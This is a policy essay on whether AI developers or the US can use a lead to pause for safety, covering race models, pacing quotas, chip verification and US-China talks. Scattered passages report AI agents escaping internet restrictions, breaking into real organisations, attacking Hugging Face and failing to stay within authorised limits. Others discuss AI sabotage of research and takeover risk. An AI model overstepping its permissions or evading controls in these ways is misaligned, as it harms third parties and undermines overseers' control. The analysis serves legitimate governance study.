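Every column starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the table assumes that knowledge from early models fully protects later ones. A three-month pause cuts the risk by 20 percentage points in the first column and by 5 in the last. Someone who considers a 55 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable can reasonably conclude that three months is not enough. But a company that has only three months, and whose rivals will continue regardless, still has a strong reason to use them.

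The 2026 experiments measured how far AI researchers could raise scores on safety benchmarks. Nobody knows how much a higher score lowers the chance of catastrophe, so the experiments cannot show which column is closest to the truth.

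## Whether the holder of a lead would spend it

The company that has to decide whether to slow down usually has a much shorter lead than its country does. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. First place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over roughly the same years.

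Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company spends its own lead, assumes a lead of at least two months. Seven weeks is slightly less, and would not allow much safety work. By Gan's formula, a one-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 72 percent if safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power, or to 68 percent if it also gets the computing power that capability research had been using.

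A company's real lead could be longer or shorter than seven weeks. The Decoder's median measures how long a single model stays first, so a company that replaces its own top model can stay ahead for longer. A model can also take first place by a very small margin. When Claude Fable 5 did so in June 2026, it scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, ProPakistani reported. The frontier had been rising by about a point a month, so Anthropic was at most about a month ahead, and the scores have a margin of error of several points.

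If a company with a seven-week lead stopped alone for six months, an American rival that kept its pace would pass it in the second month. As with Marsh's Plan B, companies can use the national lead only if they slow down together.

### Ways to pool a national lead

American companies could pool the lead by merging their projects, agreeing among themselves to slow down, or following rules that the government imposes on all of them.

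A merger removes the rival that makes a leader afraid to pause. Aschenbrenner's national project would do this, and so would OpenAI's old promise to assist a careful competitor that was close to AGI. Either would also concentrate control of the technology in one organisation, which Marsh feared.

An agreement keeps the companies separate, but each gains by breaking it. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. The AI Futures Project thought companies could accept a common limit on risk once there were outside assessors they all trusted. They could then reduce the risk step by step while watching one another. The group called this very fragile, because a single defector could send everyone back to racing.

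Competition law may also hinder cooperation on safety. The Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by weighing their effects on competition. Gan argued that limits on the pace of research differ from agreements on prices or output, but he didn't claim that exempting such limits from competition law would be harmless. A law firm had already warned of antitrust problems with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

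Government rules would bind companies that do not want to slow down. In a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The blueprint came a day after a White House executive order on AI innovation and security, and around the same time as a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, as Khan (2026) noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

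The AI Futures Project believed that the government could require companies to slow down at once, with little preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no law allows this. The group acknowledged that some of its proposals might need congressional approval, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. Other critics warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

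### Four ways to pace American developers

The AI Futures Project proposed four rules. It suggested starting with the simplest, and using only one of the second and third.

1. A temporary halt. Companies may not improve their best models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. Quotas for computing power. Companies must use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. They may do what they like with the remaining 5 percent.
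3. An age limit on research assistants. Companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors with the access of an employee estimate the danger of each company's work over a coming period, and the government sets a maximum.

A company could partly evade the halt by generating training data beforehand. Its engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run, although they could not train a new frontier model.

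Under the quotas, a company could pass off capability research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference. Publication is meant to remove the incentive, because a company that did capability research on the published share would fund it alone but share the benefit with every competitor. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. The group therefore proposed starting with a safety quota of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules on publication worked. It would also stop companies from training on their customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, since either would turn serving customers into research.

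Gan's equation for research speed gives a rough idea of how much lead the quotas would use. If a company spends a constant share of its computing power on capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months at a share of 50 percent, then

length of takeoff in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50% ÷ research share))

The AI Futures Project assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, which raises the effective share for capabilities to 10 percent. Takeoff would then last about 28 months, a delay of 10 months. If safety research did not help capabilities, the delay would be about 15 months. No company since GPT-4 has had a public lead of 10 months. A 10-month delay would also use most of the year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

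The quotas would also add most of their time early in takeoff, whereas the group preferred to slow down late. An age limit has more effect late, because models are then improving so fast that a nine-month-old one is far behind. It also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Under such a limit, the public would get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them. People who doubt that AI will speed up research may accept an age limit more readily, since they expect to lose little by it.

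A cap on risk rewards a company for slowing down only when that makes its work safer. It could also reward other precautions, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or using a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. The group thought that a cap could lower the chance of AI takeover to about 40 percent. Spread across three companies over 18 months, that is about 1 percent per company per month. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would be allowed only about 0.6 percent a month. For comparison, American aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion for each hour of flight.

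The cap depends on assessors who can estimate the danger and resist pressure from the companies. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Quotas are cruder but harder to abuse, since they apply to every company equally and auditors can measure compliance.

The AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing would be right once a company had an Automated Coder, but thought it risky to wait until then. The government might change its mind, or officials might not agree that the milestone had been reached until AI had become even more dangerous. The group wanted to test a milder rule immediately, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research.

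### When a lead gives room for caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much caution a lead allows. Their model is a fuller version of the one in Bostrom's later book. A team's score is its capability minus its chosen safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

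A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities,

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win.

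At an enmity of 1, the same lead supports a safety level of only 0.3 and leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the teams therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, until the leader is completely safe.

The chance of disaster also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The paper's formulas give these results when capability varies as widely as safety does:

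| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because a team that sees a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners. This suggests that publishing precise measurements of company leads could do harm. Adding teams usually makes things worse in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues considered mergers the most useful way to reduce the number. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. The model also doesn't measure capability in units of time, so it can't be used to work out how much safety a team with a seven-week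 lead would choose.

### When two companies would pause together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment and in society's preparations, rises at a constant rate, slower than a firm developing at full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

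The outcome depends on the effective danger, a single number for how risky it would be to race from the threshold onwards. The firms always race if

effective danger < (1 − g) × (α − β)

and always racing stops being an equilibrium if

effective danger > (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, α is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β is how much it loses from its rival's. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

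Whether a leader with a given lead slows down can depend on what it expects its rival to do. With an effective danger of 0.9, a leader with a small lead that expects its rival to race forever does slightly better by racing (a payoff of 0.3448) than by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again (0.3396). If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it slows down first.

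When the leader does slow down, it uses up its whole lead. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety does. If the safety threshold rises at half of full speed and the leader keeps to it, a follower that is three months behind takes six months to catch up. After that, both firms keep to the slower pace because they fear the disaster and a return to racing. If safety is too far behind when the leader has to decide, waiting is not worth it to the leader, and it races on.

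Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to maintain, because a firm that uses its models internally before releasing them can race without its rivals noticing. If two firms agree to advance at half speed but one secretly continues at full speed, it will be three months ahead by the time the other notices six months later. At intermediate levels of danger, the agreement holds only if rivals detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh pointed out that evaluators working inside the companies could help detect it sooner. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, which by the same calculation would be a hidden lead of about three weeks.

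So information about rivals increases risk when teams make a single choice, and can reduce it when they can respond to what they learn. AI companies can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant here. The firms in their model have some advantages that real ones lack, since safety progresses at the same rate whatever they do and only two of them have to cooperate. But they care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and real firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to slow down.

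### The value of a month to a racing company

Gan's November 2026 model of competition has three companies and adds a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout takeoff.

A company that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. By the same formula, a seven-week lead gives it a 36 percent chance, barely more than the one-third chance it would have with no lead.

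Companies still race, because each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the industry. A month of delay reduces a company's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, mostly because the company becomes less likely to win. It accepts the delay only if the danger from its work, added up over the whole takeoff, falls by three times as much, or about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule binds all three companies, no company falls behind a rival, and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

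| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone, two keep racing | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and 20 months | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
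| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A company that restrains itself alone reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. A common rule that uses a year of national lead does better, but the largest reduction requires a delay of 51 months, which is longer than any lead would be.

Immediately publishing every capability finding in full would also end the race in this model, because no company could get ahead. But foreign rivals would get the findings too, so the country would lose its lead.

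Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause that much racing, but not whether competition is what makes real companies race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, a common rule without a limit on delay lowers it to about 4 percent, and competition explains less of the difference. The companies in the model cannot change course during takeoff, so it does not cover a leader that races first and pauses later.

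### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies. In every round, each player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and earned more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units on offer in each round.

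Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, in which a winner lost everything earned in the game. A player who chose unsafe development in every round reached the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not behave more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of how much risk each player liked to take did not predict their choices.

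The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weak. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect, was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead did not reduce unsafe play.

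Players who were ahead behaved more calmly, which is some comfort to a leader that hopes to slow down, but a rival that takes more risks because it is behind may cause the disaster that the leader slowed down to avoid. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, and the players were members of the public rather than executives answering to investors.

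### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If seven weeks, the typical lead since 2024, is too short to be significant, a typical leader in that period would not have met the condition. Under this policy, a company that is close to its rivals may continue development even when its safeguards are inadequate, and so may each rival that reasons the same way.

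On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. For the sake of safety, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. The delay appears to have provided real protection. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

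OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and its Pro version ranked first on the Epoch index until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos. Anthropic gave up sales and public standing, but it could still use Mythos in its own research. It delayed the release without pausing development, and the delay did not use up its research lead in the way Greenblatt's Plan C requires.

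The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July made companies stop some of their development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, a pause that lasted two weeks according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Rivals carried on, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, claiming that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

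Anthropic also stopped some work after disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. Neither company seems to have lost much ground, perhaps because both stopped only part of their work and did so at about the same time.

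In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit any company to stop, and the signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios also pointed to the money at stake, with about 40 percent of the stock market tied to expectations about AI.

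*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report by the Institute for Progress, agreed with the signatories that some preparation was justified. But it found less evidence about how much automated research would speed up AI, or how dangerous the result would be. A government that shares this uncertainty may prepare to slow companies down but be unwilling to do it.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time without an end date. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed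 US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Within days, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group. OpenAI stopped even though its rivals were this close, which counts against the view that a company will never pause without a comfortable lead. But it was responding to models that it could not reliably contain. A company whose models seemed to behave well would find it harder to justify stopping for months of alignment research.

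The White House Accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September, did not change this. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but the accord included no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model, audits that pushed every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would cut it to about 4 percent, because companies could no longer use some of the added safety to go faster.

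By November Amodei was calling for speed limits in law, which would apply to Anthropic's American competitors as well as to Anthropic.

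## What is left when the lead is gone

A leader that pauses, alone or under a common rule, relies on an estimate of how long its rival needs to catch up. The estimate can be wrong because the rival has closed the gap, either gradually or all at once, or because the gap was never as wide as the leader believed.

### How a lead disappears

A gradual loss of the lead is hard to detect because a single strong release can change the measured lead by several months. Suppose, for illustration, that the follower releases a strong model every three months, that each measurement of the lead is typically off by two months, and that the true lead shrinks by two months a year. After two years, a six-month lead would have shrunk to two months, but an analyst with eight measurements still could not confidently tell the decline from chance.

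A breakthrough by the follower would be easier to notice, because its next model would be clearly better, but the leader would still learn of it late. If the follower takes three months to train a model with its new method and tests it for six weeks before release, the leader learns of the method at least four and a half months after its discovery, and the whole national lead may be no longer than that.

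Theft could stay hidden longest, because a follower that ran a stolen model only in its own laboratories would give the leader no outward sign until it released something better. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, though this is a judgement, not a documented finding.

A leader can also discover that it misjudged its lead, even when the lead has barely changed. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's R1 made people reassess the American lead in January 2025. But V3, the model R1 was built on, had been public for about a month, and Amodei described it as roughly on trend.

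Many in Washington were similarly surprised in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". In late 2022, some experts had put it at three years or more. Washington was now asking how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to persuade other countries to adopt American AI, but not whether to slow down.

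Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had just released one of the new Chinese models. People also overestimated how much of the lead was gone, since K3 was still more than four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A government might have abandoned a pause that week without good reason.

### A 12-month pause on a 6-month lead

Suppose a leader believes its rival needs 12 months to catch up, so it plans a 12-month pause. After five months, it learns that the true figure was six. It has one month left instead of the seven it expected.

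If the leader restarts at once and the rival keeps its pace, the leader stays one month ahead. But the leader first has to move its chips back from safety research and prepare new training runs. If that takes two months, the rival passes it in month 6 and is a month ahead when the leader restarts in month 7.

The leader's position could be even worse, depending on how it found out. Suppose the rival released a model in month 5 that was one month of progress behind the leader, and this was how the leader found out. If the rival had already used that model internally for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it reached that level in the middle of month 4. At the same pace, it would have caught up with the leader a month later, two weeks before the release.

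Five months of safety work still have some value. Under Gan's formula and his assumption about research productivity, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and a 5-month pause cuts it to about 43 percent. The shorter pause helps this much only if the leader can use what it has learned by then. A team that planned to spend eight months developing methods and four checking them would have checked nothing by month 5. A leader unsure of its lead should therefore check each method as it goes, even if the full programme then takes longer.

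### What the leader can still do

Marsh wrote that during takeoff the leader can race to superintelligence and trust a superhuman AI, sabotage the developers trailing it, or make a deal with them. He called the first two options terrible. A leader could also accept that its rival has caught up and put its effort into defences.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, sorts the possibilities by what governments do. In a "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies and little intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep one another's progress slow by threatening to interfere. In "Off Switch and Halt", they build the technical and legal means to stop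 dangerous AI work, and eventually use them for a global moratorium. MIRI rated the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Only the national project has to keep a lead over other countries, and that is one of seven difficult challenges MIRI listed for it. The halt needs no lead, but MIRI thought it might have to last for decades. The ratings come from people who regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. A reader who expects alignment to be easier would lower the ratings in the first column, and the national project would then look bad mainly because of the risks of war and a lasting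 authoritarian regime.

### Racing on

A leader that has lost its margin can keep going at full speed and hand the safety work to AI systems earlier than planned. The argument for this is that if nobody can stop the other side, the world is better off with a careful developer in front, and AI systems may do more for alignment in a few weeks than people could in a year. Greenblatt's Plan C already ends in a quick handoff, so continuing at full speed mainly removes the months before that handoff.

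The lead was meant to give a developer months to find out whether its AIs can be trusted. Without those months, the developer hands its safety research over to the AIs based on whatever tests it has already run. Marsh thought such a handoff would probably lead to AI takeover. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every developer's capabilities are public, a leader with no margin takes no precautions.

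In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning that government officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They add that developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome. A careful developer's lead of a few days does little to prevent that.

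### Sabotaging the follower

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt, and the expectation of sabotage discourages states from trying. The approach requires little cooperation and could slow AI development without a treaty.

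It does not require a lead either, so China could use it as easily as the United States. An American project that raced to rebuild a lost lead would be an obvious target.

Deterrence of this kind also conflicts with plans to protect a lead. MIRI pointed out that security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch progress and interfere with it. A leader that wants to spend its lead on safety needs to keep rival states out, since a state that can get in to sabotage a project may also be able to steal its model. If developers stop needing many thousands of chips in one place, rivals may no longer be able to see or disrupt their work.

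Rendall and colleagues doubted that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and found it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over seemingly harmless research. But they thought a government might take that risk if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself, and compared the danger with the Cuban missile crisis.

### Accepting parity and strengthening defences

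A country that has lost its lead can still make itself harder to harm. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists resilience as one of its seven areas, meaning technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a small example, because repaired software protects its users whichever country is ahead.

Rendall and colleagues thought steering AI towards uses that favour defenders might be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. They also favoured joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation failed. If both countries know how to align an AI, it matters less which of them builds it first.

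MIRI was pessimistic about relying on defences because some weapons, such as biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against. Better defences also do little against a developer's own misaligned AI, which starts out inside them. Strong defences at parity are therefore a reasonable answer to attackers who use AI but a weak one to loss of control, which most plans to spend a lead are meant to prevent.

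### Replacing the lead with a deal

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, but an agreement between them delays it to 2040. The delay comes from limits on both countries, so the plan doesn't require either to have a lead.

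Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither side has to trust the other, because they:

1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make;
2. establish where all existing chips are, using the makers' sales records and the fact that large data centres are hard to hide;
3. move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.

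Existing companies would still train models and sell access to them, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres, have other AIs watch everything they did, and put them to work on alignment.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent, a secret project would run at about 12 percent of the speed possible with all of China's chips, by the square-root rule in Gan's model. Research that would take 18 months with all the chips would take about 12 years with the hidden ones. This is consistent with the project's own estimate that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but the calculation assumes that the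 programme gets no more chips and finds no better methods.

Critics of Plan A most often raised better algorithms as its weak point. In a discussion of the plan, one reader told the AI Futures Project that researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would add chips quickly while holding back new algorithms, so a breakthrough would do more damage than in a world with fewer chips. Another commenter said that if the US and China both knew of such an algorithm, either could use it in secret. One alternative raised in the discussion was to restrict the chip supply, which would also slow algorithmic progress. A supporter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

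The deal could also collapse. Alexander noted that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. That's one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. If the agreement failed after two years, the countries would be racing again with little of the alignment work done.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain by signing the deal and running a secret project, even if the project never produced a superintelligence, because the deal slows America. The reader therefore thought such cheating much more likely than 10 percent. The deal would help China in this way, but China would get most of that benefit without cheating. The secret project would add only its own chance of success, and would risk ending a deal that already favours the country that is behind.

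A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complained that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what every chip is doing but has no procedures for making decisions. The two countries would have to agree on when to raise the ceiling and what to do if their experts disagreed about whether a model was safe.

### What inspectors would need

Inspectors can check computing power more readily than most other parts of AI development because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it. Inspectors can determine, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how it is split between training and running finished models.

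Marsh wrote that an agreement has to address two suspicions. One is that the other side has hidden some chips. To address it, he proposed a registry of the location and owner of every powerful AI chip. The United States could start one alone, since intelligence agencies can spot large, hot data centres and the government can demand information from domestic companies.

The other suspicion is that known chips are secretly training forbidden models. Marsh proposed equipment that restricts a data centre to running models from an approved list. Companies could then keep serving customers during a slowdown, so they would have less reason to fight it than if they were ordered to unplug their chips. A few thousand vetted people would have to install and audit the equipment.

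*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors might do this without trusting the other country's chips. Guards and inspections ensure the wiring is correct. Devices called network taps then copy the data passing between chips, and computers cut off from outside networks check the copies. The design keeps the parts both sides must trust as small and simple as possible.

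None of this is ready to install. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya listed open engineering questions, including whether the optical signal would need amplifying after a tap split it and whether factories could make enough taps. He called for pilot projects, starting with a data centre restricted to running models. Alexander estimated one to two years for the technology as a whole, and he had recently recommended grants to organisations building it.

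Even one year is longer than the measured national lead of four to eight months. A government that started work on verification only after its lead had begun to disappear would probably finish too late. Delay also makes a deal harder to check, so Marsh suggested that governments start by agreeing to inspect each other's large data centres, without limiting what the centres do.

### Whether parity makes a deal likelier

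The AI Futures Project expected China to accept Plan A partly because it is behind. If China expects to lose the race, an enforced tie is a good outcome for it. At parity that incentive would weaken, although China would still have reasons to fear a loss of control.

Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that make the plan attractive to Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can show whether each side complies, but they can't settle how much power each should have.

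Parity would remove part of that disagreement, because the United States would have no lead in models left to give up. It would still have perhaps 9 to 16 times as much computing power as China, and a common ceiling would stop it from turning that advantage into better models. The two governments would still have to decide who sets the ceiling and who inspects sites linked to the military. Parity probably makes Washington more willing to accept a ceiling and Beijing less willing, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

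How badly China wants to win also matters. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise thought China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence but might feel forced to if Americans kept describing a race. If they are right, Beijing would give up less than Washington assumes by accepting a limit on the most advanced AI, and an American effort to regain a large lead could destroy the conditions for a deal.

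### Where the talks stand

Talks between the US and Chinese governments are at an early stage. At a White House summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

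Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen was to follow on 18 and 19 November, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026.

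The commitments that Bessent described set no limit on AI development and included no inspections. Even Marsh's modest first step, mutual checks of large data centres, went further. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The talks could still prepare for an agreement. The Institute for Progress recommended using them to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. An incident channel could also help a leader that is pausing, since a rival's warning about a dangerous model would reveal something about that model's capabilities. This gives each side a reason not to report the most revealing incidents.

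### The case for not slowing down

Many people draw the opposite lesson from a shrinking lead. They argue that if China is only weeks behind, any American pause long enough to be useful would let China take the lead. Chinese developers might take greater risks with alignment, as Amodei fears, so the danger of losing control would remain and the United States would have less influence over it. By Amodei's rule, democracies that have no lead cannot slow down unless China does too.

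The American advantage in chips strengthens this argument because, under Gan's equation, a follower with far fewer chips falls further behind during takeoff if it copies nothing. An American government that believed this could race now and pause later, when its lead would be longer. It would have to protect its models from theft and distillation, or the lead might not grow.

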